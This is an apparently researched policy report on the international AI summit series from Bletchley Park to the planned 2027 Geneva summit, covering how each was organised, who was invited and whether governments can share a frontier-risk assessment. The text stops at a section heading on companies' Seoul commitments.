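# International AI summits since 2023: how they are organised and whether they can build a shared assessment of frontier risks

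## What are the AI summits, and what would a shared risk assessment be?

Political leaders, AI companies and scientists have met at four international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host a fifth in June 2027. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper introducing the first meeting, listed five objectives, beginning with "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI". The agenda has since grown to include jobs, energy and access to computing power.

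| Date | Place | Official name |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | India AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit |

The Seoul and Paris dates come from *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, a survey by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA. The Geneva date comes from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). For New Delhi, Lokmat Times' *AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the dates of the whole week of events, while the title of the summit declaration gives only 18 and 19 February.

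### Frontier AI and its risks

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time; some sources call it "advanced AI". A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing computer code, summarising a contract or answering medical questions. The British hosts defined frontier AI similarly, as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the systems it covers change over time. A model that worried ministers in 2023 is ordinary now, and old test results may be a poor guide to newer models.

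Definitions of frontier AI differ. At Bletchley, governments also included some narrow systems, built for a single task, if their capabilities could cause harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, goes further and includes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), groups of agents, and robots built on frontier models. The broader definition matters in practice because tests of a model alone can miss what it does once it has tools and permission to act.

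Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned after Bletchley, sort the risks into three kinds:

- Misuse: people use AI to do harm, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons.
- Malfunction: a system fails or acts as nobody intended, up to the extreme case of loss of control, in which people cannot regain control of it or could do so only at enormous cost.
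- Effects on society: widespread use changes employment or weakens people's ability to make their own choices, even if nobody misuses the technology and nothing breaks.

In 2023 the British government concentrated on misuse and loss of control. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national policy and to existing bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Qiao and colleagues divide the risks into five categories and set different priorities. They consider crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems the most pressing because these already do damage. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood, but they still want tests for dangerous capabilities before release wherever the consequences could be hard to reverse. Their report doesn't represent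 any government's position, but it shows how far specialists can differ over priorities without disputing any findings.

### Why governments wanted a common view

Six days before the Bletchley meeting, the British prime minister explained why he had called it. He said that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to address them together without one (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*).

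Part of the problem was that companies held most of the evidence. Sunak pointed out that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, which were also competing to build the best models quickest. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers still keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public. A government without access has to rely on what a company tells it or do without the information, and governments with different access base their assessments on different evidence.

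AI capabilities were also advancing faster than governments could respond, since the best systems improve significantly from month to month and major legislation usually takes years. Bengio and colleagues call the result the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may pass a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. Governments that pool evidence still face this dilemma, but none of them has to collect all the evidence alone.

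The harm can also cross borders. A company can build a model in one country and sell it in many others, so the damage may fall on people whose government had no say over the safeguards. Developers can relocate to escape strict rules. Sunak concluded that Britain alone could not deal with AI, and used the same argument to defend inviting China.

Participants at the Bletchley summit wanted a common view of the risks but did not have one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and described the disagreements in *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, published by the Blavatnik School of Government. Some participants feared human extinction, while others, notably Meta's representatives, were fairly relaxed about the downsides. Martin belonged to a middle group that saw several separate and manageable problems. He recalled that governments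 had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while giving less attention to the software flaws behind everyday data theft. This disagreement is about where to direct limited effort, and more science will not necessarily resolve it.

### Declarations, sherpas and secretariats

A summit usually ends with a declaration that the participating governments endorse. The declaration is a political statement and is not legally binding, so no parliament has to ratify it and a government that ignores it faces no legal penalty. The wording also leaves governments free to decide how to act. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments resolved to understand frontier risks together and to act on them "as appropriate", and they recognised that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration,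 New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, lists 89 countries and organisations as endorsers. They mostly "take note of" platforms and principles that the text calls voluntary, which in diplomatic language means that they acknowledge them without promising to follow them.

Martin thought "summit" may have been the wrong word, since it suggests leaders arguing until four in the morning over a text with legal force. Bletchley was more of a conference. But a weak text can still have consequences. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the meeting, and Bengio and colleagues trace the mandate for their review to Bletchley. A host may also publish a chair's summary, which is its own account of the discussions, as the UK government did with its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

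Leaders rarely negotiate such texts line by line. Each relies on a sherpa, a personal negotiator who works through the agenda and wording with the other sherpas before the meeting. Sunak gave much of this work to two "Prime Minister's Representatives", Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, who began talks with other countries and AI companies in September 2023. For Geneva, the Swiss government has appointed a Delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN. She is part sherpa and part public figurehead, and is to shape the summit's direction and bring in senior participants.

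A secretariat is the staff who support a meeting or document by circulating drafts and keeping records. If it is permanent, it can also check whether last year's promises were kept. The International AI Safety Report has a secretariat, with staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The summits have relied on each host country instead. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) described them as an "improvised sequence" and listed the form of a secretariat among five design elements that organisers should examine.

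### Four degrees of agreement

A shared risk assessment is a view of AI risks that several governments hold in common. Governments can share a great deal or very little, so it helps to separate four degrees:

- Agreed wording: governments endorse the same text about risk.
- Agreed evidence: governments accept the same body of scientific findings as their starting point.
- Agreed measurement: governments test AI systems by the same methods and accept each other's results.
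- Agreed judgment: governments concur on how likely and how severe a risk is, and on what finding would call for action.

This scale is this report's own way of judging what the summits have achieved, and no summit has adopted it. Governments need not reach its degrees in order. Two governments could both decide on a precaution before they had tested anything together. They might also share test methods for cyberattacks while sharing only a sentence on loss of control.

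Suppose two governments want to know whether a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than with, say, the internet alone.

Governments can agree on wording more easily than on how likely or how near a risk is. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about frontier risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China can both sign that statement even if one thinks the danger is imminent and the other thinks it is remote, because it contains no probability or date.

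To agree on evidence, governments must accept the same findings, including awkward ones. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop weapons. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date, and a later one found substantial help on stand-in tasks. Reading the literature can't fill some gaps, because much of the relevant data is classified and a study that came too close to real weapons work might break national law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Two governments could accept all of this and still share only mixed evidence with known gaps.

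Measurement is harder, because results depend heavily on the choice of test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison.

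Results from laboratory work were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of how language models affect novices' performance in this kind of biology. The organisers randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or only the internet during eight weeks of hands-on work, according to an account on the site of the AI evaluator METR (2026). Although many experts had predicted a larger effect, Active Site, the group behind the trial, reported in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* "some confidence there was not a large effect", along with signs of modest help on individual tasks.

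So a government that relied on computer tasks would report a large effect, and one that relied on the laboratory would report a small one, even if neither had made a mistake. To reach agreed measurement, the two governments would have to settle which tasks count, who the test subjects are, what the comparison group may use and whether the model's safeguards are on. Each would then have to accept a result it had not produced. According to the UK government (2023), ten countries and the European Union agreed with leading companies at Bletchley to collaborate on testing new models. That is a start on the third degree, but collaborating on tests is a smaller commitment than accepting another state's results.

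Now grant the two governments all of this. They run one laboratory trial and both accept what it shows: with the model, a determined novice's chance of completing the work rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. (These figures, and the ones that follow, are invented.) To turn that into a risk they need two more numbers, the number of people who would seriously try and the share of them who could get the materials. The added risk is then

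people who try × share who get the materials × added chance of success.

Government A expects 50 attempts in a decade and thinks half would get the materials. It therefore estimates 50 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25 additional weapons per decade. Government B expects two attempts and thinks controls on materials would stop nine in ten, which gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.002. The estimates differ by a factor of 125, although the two governments have signed the same text, accepted the same studies and trusted the same trial. Another trial of the model would not close the gap. Estimates of how many people would try depend largely on intelligence agencies, which do not readily show foreign governments their sources. The two governments may also disagree about severity, since a country with good disease surveillance and ready vaccines has less to fear from an outbreak.

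Specialists do disagree about this. Some of the experts whose views Bengio and colleagues report think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that current models do raise the risk and that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed for an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes get past the barrier, but it concerns chemistry and doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The laboratory trial, whose results came out two months later, is better evidence about ordinary novices, but it tested models from mid-2025,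 which newer ones have since replaced.

Governments that agreed on an estimate of the risk could still disagree about how to respond. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each applied stronger safeguards to new models without definitive evidence that the models were dangerous enough to need them, because neither company could rule it out. Government A could adopt that rule and ask a company to hold back any model if testers cannot rule out that it would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Government B could require proof of danger before delaying a release, arguing that the same abilities speed up medical research and that screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the danger without restricting the model.

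## How has each summit been organised, from Bletchley Park to Geneva?

The host of an AI summit decides almost everything about it, including its length, guest list, agenda and name. The series has no charter or permanent office that could overrule the host. Velasco and colleagues noted in January 2025 that the format relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and win commitments from the guests. They added that the early hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, and that later hosts might know less.

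### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Sunak announced the first summit during a visit to Washington in June 2023, leaving less than five months to organise it. His two representatives dealt with governments and companies, while officials held preparatory discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association.

About 100 guests came for the two days. On the first day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, led a series of roundtables. Four of them covered risks: misuse, sudden jumps in what models can do, loss of control, and the effects of building frontier AI into society. Another four covered what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should each do about these risks. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

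The hosts of the Bletchley Park summit deliberately kept the meeting small and its subject narrow. There was no trade exhibition, and with so few guests a minister could spend most of a day discussing frontier risks with people who built the systems. People without an invitation could go to the AI Fringe, a separate programme of talks in London that week.

The British government also arranged the next two meetings before the summit ended. South Korea would co-host a short virtual summit within about six months, and France would hold the next full in-person meeting a year later.

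### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit followed the format of that interim plan. On 21 May 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a leaders' session by video link. The next day, Donelan and the South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers in Seoul. South Korea also held a separate AI forum for a wider audience that day.

The division of labour was sensible, because leaders could endorse a text in a short call without travelling and ministers had a day for the detail, but it made Seoul look like a lesser event. When the Swiss minister Albert Rösti listed the previous hosts in September 2026, he named Britain, France and India but not South Korea, according to *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), a report in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche.

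Seoul nonetheless broadened the agenda. The British had concentrated on safety, and the hosts in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity as priorities. Velasco and colleagues treat the meeting as a precedent for a summit that covers the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks. They also cite it as an example of one summit building on another, because governments in Seoul got companies to promise to use the Paris summit to present their plans for managing severe risks.

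Britain's link to the summits weakened soon afterwards. Sunak, who had founded the series, called a general election on the day the ministers met in Seoul. He lost it in July and left office before the next summit.

### Paris, February 2025

France held its summit about three months later than the original plan. President Emmanuel Macron co-chaired it with Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and gave the preparation to a special envoy, Anne Bouverot. Working groups prepared five themes over the preceding months:

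- AI in the public interest
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

The two official days came at the end of a week of events. Scientists met first, at a conference outside Paris, and a weekend of cultural events followed. A large forum took place on 10 February at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. The leaders held their plenary session there the next day, while companies had a business programme elsewhere in the city. Participants came from more than 100 countries.

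The programme now covered much more than frontier risks. Safety came mainly under "trust in AI", one of five themes, and a minister could attend the whole summit and hear little about it. Velasco and colleagues, writing just before the meeting, expected the broader French programme to bring in more countries and more kinds of participant. But they also thought the organisers would have to deal with many more technology companies than the few that build the most advanced models, and that the talks could get caught up in older disputes, such as how to govern social media. They doubted whether all of these subjects needed coordinated action at a summit.

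### New Delhi, February 2026

India held by far the largest summit. It ran for five days at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and combined a meeting of leaders with a public exhibition and a long programme of talks. The Indian government grouped the agenda under three words, "people, planet, progress", and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, science, economic growth and access to computing power.

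Reports put the number of visitors in New Delhi at 500,000, and the site was overcrowded. Most came to see an exhibition or hear a talk and took no part in negotiations, so the figure is not comparable with the guest list of about 100 at Bletchley Park. The diplomatic meeting inside the fair was much smaller. Swissinfo (2026) describes a working session on the Thursday for heads of state and ministers, with Modi and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, among those present.

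Leaders can still talk in a small room as the summits grow, but the growth puts pressure on the organisers, who have to run a trade fair and a diplomatic conference in the same place with the same staff. A host with half a million visitors can also call the event a success whatever the leaders agreed, whereas after Bletchley Park a British minister had little to point to except the texts and promises from the discussions.

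### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The summits' titles reflect these choices. Only Britain used "Safety" in its title, and South Korea and Switzerland named their meetings after the host city. The Geneva summit also has a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

The summits began to broaden their agenda beyond safety before the change of government in Washington. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity in the spring before the Paris summit, when Joe Biden was still president. Velasco and colleagues described the French themes in a memo published the month before J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI and not its safety. American pressure may have made it easier for later hosts to continue in this direction.

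A simpler explanation is that each host could set the agenda without anyone's permission and chose one that suited it. Britain's prime minister was worried about frontier risks and wanted his country to lead efforts to address them. France wanted to attract investment and promote its own AI companies. India wanted AI to serve development and poorer countries to have a larger role.

Safety has become a smaller part of the official agendas. It took up nearly all of the programme at Bletchley Park, but was one of three priorities in Seoul, part of one of five themes in Paris, and the subject of one of seven working groups in New Delhi. These counts are a rough measure because they do not show how much time each topic received, and a single working group could still do serious work on frontier risks. They do show how many other topics ministers and their staff now have to deal with.

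### How Switzerland became the next host

The Swiss bid began in Paris at the time of the French summit, when Rösti, whose ministry's responsibilities include communications, suggested that Switzerland could hold one too. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*, he thought it would be a good way to position the country's universities and companies.

A discussion paper from his ministry (UVEK in German, DETEC in English) shows how informal the next step was. The ministry released it more than a year after officials seem to have written it (UVEK, 2026). Swiss officials were already in contact with their Indian counterparts, who had told them when the New Delhi summit would take place. The ministry advised that it was time to give India a clear signal about whether Switzerland would host the summit after that. It asked the Federal Council, the seven-member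 Swiss government, to decide, and argued that the summits were gaining geopolitical importance.

In June 2025, the Swiss Federal Council stated in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it intended to host the summit, and it told two ministries to start preparing with India. It confirmed the plan in January 2026, but its *AI Summit 2027* (2026) explained that the final decision would come at the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin announced the decision there on 19 February.

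In practice, a country that wants to host tells the current host, the two governments work together for about a year, and the summit confirms the arrangement. This is quick and avoids a contest. It also means that nobody asks a candidate what it intends to do about frontier risks before it is chosen.

The United Arab Emirates has already been named in the same way as host for 2028, the year after Geneva. Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland looked forward to working with the Emirates. Swissinfo and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) both reported this, but relied on Parmelin's remarks. The Emirates has about two years' notice, far more than Britain had.

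### Preparations for Geneva, June 2027

Rösti announced the dates in July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue, a meeting on AI governance that brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he said Switzerland would stress the participation of developing countries. He also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and the practical use of AI.

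The Swiss Federal Council settled how the summit would be organised five weeks later (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Rösti's ministry leads the work, with help from the ministries for foreign affairs and for economic affairs, education and research. Fabiola Gianotti, the government's Delegate, coordinates all of them. She has lived in Geneva for more than twenty years, and from 2016 to 2025 she ran CERN, which many states fund jointly. That background is unusual for a summit organiser, but it may help her bring scientists and diplomats together, as this summit has to do.

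The main event will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre next to Geneva airport. According to an event listing by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, two other gatherings will run alongside it: the AI for Good Global Summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and the third edition of PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI. Geneva will therefore have a two-day official meeting with much larger crowds around it, as Paris and New Delhi did, but other organisations will help run the surrounding events.

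Preparatory events began in 2026 under the name "Road to Geneva". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes them as thematic meetings and consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Outside groups organise many of them, and the summit's organisers approve them for the programme. One was *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a full-day conference near Lausanne in November run by C4DT, the digital trust centre at the Swiss technical university EPFL. It addressed the dependence of middle-sized countries on American and Chinese AI. The arrangement is cheap and lets many people take part, but it leaves the choice of subjects largely to whoever has the staff and money to organise a conference.

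#### Money

The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, paid from the existing budget with contributions from third parties. Netzwoche called the budget rather small, but Rösti was sure the summit would succeed.

The companies with the most reason to sponsor a summit on AI may be the ones whose products are under discussion. The government has promised that financial contributions will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. That promise covers the most important points, but it doesn't settle what sponsors may get in return outside the official agenda, such as a stand or a place to present their products.

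#### The dispute over the agenda

The Federal Council has set two priorities for Geneva: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". On paper, safety has a larger share than it had in Paris or New Delhi. But the second priority is about how people use AI, and a government could fill that half of the programme with privacy, hospital software and school policy without discussing whether the most capable models are dangerous. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework is meant to stay open enough for new developments, so the content is still undecided.

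In September, Rösti said that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. Of the two halves of the motto, innovation and trust, he left innovation mainly to companies and researchers and saw the state's role in trust. No country, he said, could on its own answer the open questions about regulation.

Swiss specialists advised the government in the spring. GenAI Zürich, a conference on generative AI, and the foundation ICT4Peace held a roundtable on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate, and collected 55 written submissions. They published the results in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce only principles. They asked for things people could use afterwards, such as templates for auditing AI systems, training materials and pilot projects,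 and for a way to follow up on them.

The contributors agreed most strongly on open and trustworthy infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI skills, human rights and humanitarian law, and help for smaller states, and gave frontier risks little prominence. Some people at the roundtable wanted the summit to move the debate beyond "risk rhetoric alone" towards resilience and good practice. In many of the written submissions, however, contributors asked for compatible ways of classifying risks and evaluating safety across countries, which is close to agreed measurement. The organisers do not claim that the contributors are representative, and the group was heavily Swiss, so its interest in small businesses and the shortage of local investors is unsurprising. Still, the host consulted these people early, and if it followed their advice, the meeting would be useful but would cover little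 about the most capable systems.

Members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, pushed in the other direction. In early October, members from every parliamentary group demanded that the government put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* for the news site Watson. Agreement across all the groups, from the Greens to the right-wing Swiss People's Party, is uncommon.

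Reports of the government's response differ. On 13 November it opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Twelve days later Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, wrote in *Parldigi direkt*, a monthly column by politicians, that the Federal Council had hesitated at first but now supported a set of identical motions from all the parliamentary groups, which called for more ambition and the money to match (Andrey, 2026). The two reports probably concern different motions, since Inside IT calls the rejected one the first. If so, the government is willing to aim higher and spend more, but has not accepted a commitment to seek binding rules. Andrey also campaigns for the motions, so he has reason to present the response as a success.

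Andrey's proposals are much more specific than the official programme. He calls for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also wants independent testing, because manufacturers still largely check their own models. He thinks Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do this for AI, as the government laboratory at Spiez does for chemical and biological hazards. As a single member of parliament, he cannot put any of this on the agenda. But if the host took up the testing proposal, the Geneva summit would spend time on the third degree of agreement, which needs technical work that leaders cannot do in their session.

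### What one host passes to the next

Hosts pass on their experience quite well. Britain helped to run Seoul, India co-chaired Paris before it organised its own summit, and Swiss officials worked with India for months before Parmelin's announcement. Each new host has been able to learn from the previous one how to handle invitations, security and drafting. Although the summits' title has changed, political leaders still take part, companies still attend alongside governments, and the scientific review that began at Bletchley Park has continued.

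Unfinished business is carried from one summit to the next less reliably. Velasco and colleagues credited the regular meetings with keeping participants accountable, and the companies' promise in Seoul to report in Paris supports this view, since the promise had a deadline only because the next summit had a date. However, their memo predates the Paris summit, when only two summits had taken place, and organisers of those summits had contributed to the workshop behind it. France was not obliged to reserve time for checking the Seoul promise, and Switzerland does not have to return to a question that India left open.

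No later host has repeated Bletchley Park's small, single-subject format for a whole summit, and the gaps between summits have grown. Seoul followed Bletchley Park after less than seven months, and Paris followed Seoul after nearly nine. New Delhi came a year after Paris, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. A longer gap gives a small country time to prepare, which it probably needs for a two-day meeting with 6 million francs. But Andrey points out that the systems under discussion change in weeks and months. Ministers who discussed the newest models in February 2026 will not have another summit to discuss later ones until June 2027.

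## Which states and companies are invited, and who decides?

Each host has drawn up its own guest list. Velasco and colleagues warned that the choice could look opaque or biased, because a country that isn't invited has no published criterion to appeal to. Switzerland, perhaps with a partner, will decide who is invited to the 2027 meeting in Geneva. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates announced it would co-host that meeting, but that nobody had confirmed this by March 2026.

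### The Bletchley list

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, wanted a tightly focused meeting and had a small venue. He planned for about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's list, published the day before the meeting, has 27 governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. These total 120, so either some guests represented two organisations or the figure of 100 was approximate.

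Sources give different numbers of countries at the Bletchley summit, mostly because they count differently. Velasco and colleagues give 28 participants, including the European Union but not Britain, the host. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, includes Britain and gives 28 countries plus the EU. Both counts refer to the same 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration. The official attendee list differs from the signatories only in that it includes New Zealand, which joined the declaration the following year, and omits Chile, which signed at the summit.

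A British minister later defended the selection by saying that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy, according to UK Parliament records. Including both China and India made that majority easier to reach. Africa, with 54 states, had three places (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and Latin America had two (Brazil and Chile).

On the second day Sunak narrowed the group again. The National lists the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN at his first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. The host therefore wrote two guest lists for Bletchley, a wider one for ministers and a much shorter one for leaders.

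### From 28 countries to 100

Velasco and colleagues say that the Seoul organisers kept this arrangement, inviting the same participants and holding the leaders' session with the same smaller group. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU in that session. The UK government reported that 27 nations supported the joint statement from the ministers' day, while Jackson's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) counted representatives of 20 governments at the summit. These figures probably differ because being invited, signing a statement and sending a delegation are separate things.

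France invited more countries than earlier hosts had. The month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries to attend, about three times as many as at Bletchley.

India issued invitations on a similar scale. Its foreign ministry counted 100 countries in New Delhi, with 20 world leaders and 45 delegations led by ministers, according to The Tribune. The summit focused strongly on poorer countries, but rich ones also attended, and 30 of the official delegations came from Europe. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on an Indian government site, also lists 20 international organisations and gives total attendance as about 600,000, compared with 500,000 in other reports.

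The number of countries at a summit is a poor guide to who had authority to agree to anything. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* lists the leaders of India, Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka among those in New Delhi, while the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (NBC News, 2026) reports attendees' impression, not based on a count, that the meeting was open to far more people than earlier ones but had fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. Twenty leaders is about twice the number of governments and bodies in Sunak's small session at Bletchley, but a leader who gives a speech to a full hall may settle less than one who spends an afternoon at a table of ten.

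### A small group or everyone?

The argument for small meetings predates the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2006 article on climate change in which the political scientist David Victor argued for beginning with the countries that matter most. A few large economies emit most greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them would deal with most of the problem. Opening the negotiation to every state adds many governments whose emissions hardly matter but whose consent is still needed. Each can ask for something in return, and the easiest way to satisfy them all is to promise less.

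Agreement gets harder as more parties join, partly because there are more pairs that might disagree. A group of n parties contains n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs. The eleven parties in the Seoul leaders' session made 55 pairs, the 29 signatories at Bletchley made 406, and a summit of 100 countries has 4,950. Countries negotiate in blocs, so the real burden grows more slowly than the number of pairs. If everyone has to accept the text, it can also contain only what the least willing government will accept.

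Victor's argument fits frontier AI well in one respect. Companies in a handful of countries, above all the United States and China, build the most capable models, so a small group could include nearly every government with direct power over them. But emissions cuts by the largest emitters benefit countries outside the group whether or not they accept the reasoning, while an agreement among ten governments on how dangerous a model is gives the other 180 only an opinion they didn't help form.

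The summits offer some support for the argument that smaller groups can agree on more. At Bletchley, all 29 signatories endorsed general language about risk, while the smaller group on the second day agreed to cooperate on testing models. However, that group was mostly American allies, who may have agreed because they already trusted each other, and a different ten countries might have agreed on nothing. Seoul is a counterexample, because the larger group of 27 there promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. That is more ambitious than anything in a general declaration, although the thresholds themselves still had to be developed.

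Governments and researchers in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) have answered the case for small groups partly on grounds of fairness. Hickok and colleagues, two of whom work at a research centre in Delhi, point out that more than 80% of people live in what they call the Global Majority. Those people will live with the effects of AI, but an assembly of AI powers would exclude nearly all their governments. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint about "a small club of rich countries" deciding for the rest, and concede that it is hard to say which countries are "AI-leading". A test based on computing power would produce a different list from one based on research talent or on having an AI law.

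The other answer is that a small group would get the risks wrong. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke in New Delhi of a "Global South-led perspective" that balances innovation with equity and real-world impact. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection by researchers at Carnegie India, Singh, Ranjan and colleagues describe the summits' focus shifting from existential risk at Bletchley to real-world impact in New Delhi. A government that worries mainly about AI failing in its hospitals, or about having to rent foreign models indefinitely, would not focus on the risks that worried Sunak.

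Language is a practical reason to include more countries, even for someone who cares only about frontier risks. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reported that language came up in almost every session she attended in New Delhi. Developers do most of their work in English, which fewer than 20% of people speak. If testers also work mainly in English, they may miss a safeguard that fails in Hindi or Swahili, and a government where people speak those languages can supply evidence that the AI powers lack. A country can contribute test results without having a veto over the summit's text, so including more countries doesn't require 100 governments to negotiate the wording.

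Velasco and colleagues propose giving the small group and the large one separate parts of the same summit. Until a host adopts a similar plan, each has to choose between the weaknesses of a small group and those of a large one. The last two hosts chose a large group.

### Why companies have a seat

Unlike most diplomatic summits, AI summits give companies a place beside ministers, because the companies hold the models and much of the evidence about them. Velasco and colleagues add that companies bring technical knowledge and have to carry out much of what a summit agrees. They also think the meetings strengthened the companies' safety teams, because those teams could point to a public promise when they argued with coworkers.

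The guest list at Bletchley included the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI), but also the chip designers Nvidia and Arm, the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent, the defence firms Palantir and Helsing, and several small safety organisations. Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). On the second day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI joined Sunak's session on testing.

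Jackson lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies in Seoul. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google attended the Paris summit and, a year later, the New Delhi summit, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended. The leading American developers have therefore attended throughout, while the participating countries and the topics have changed.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

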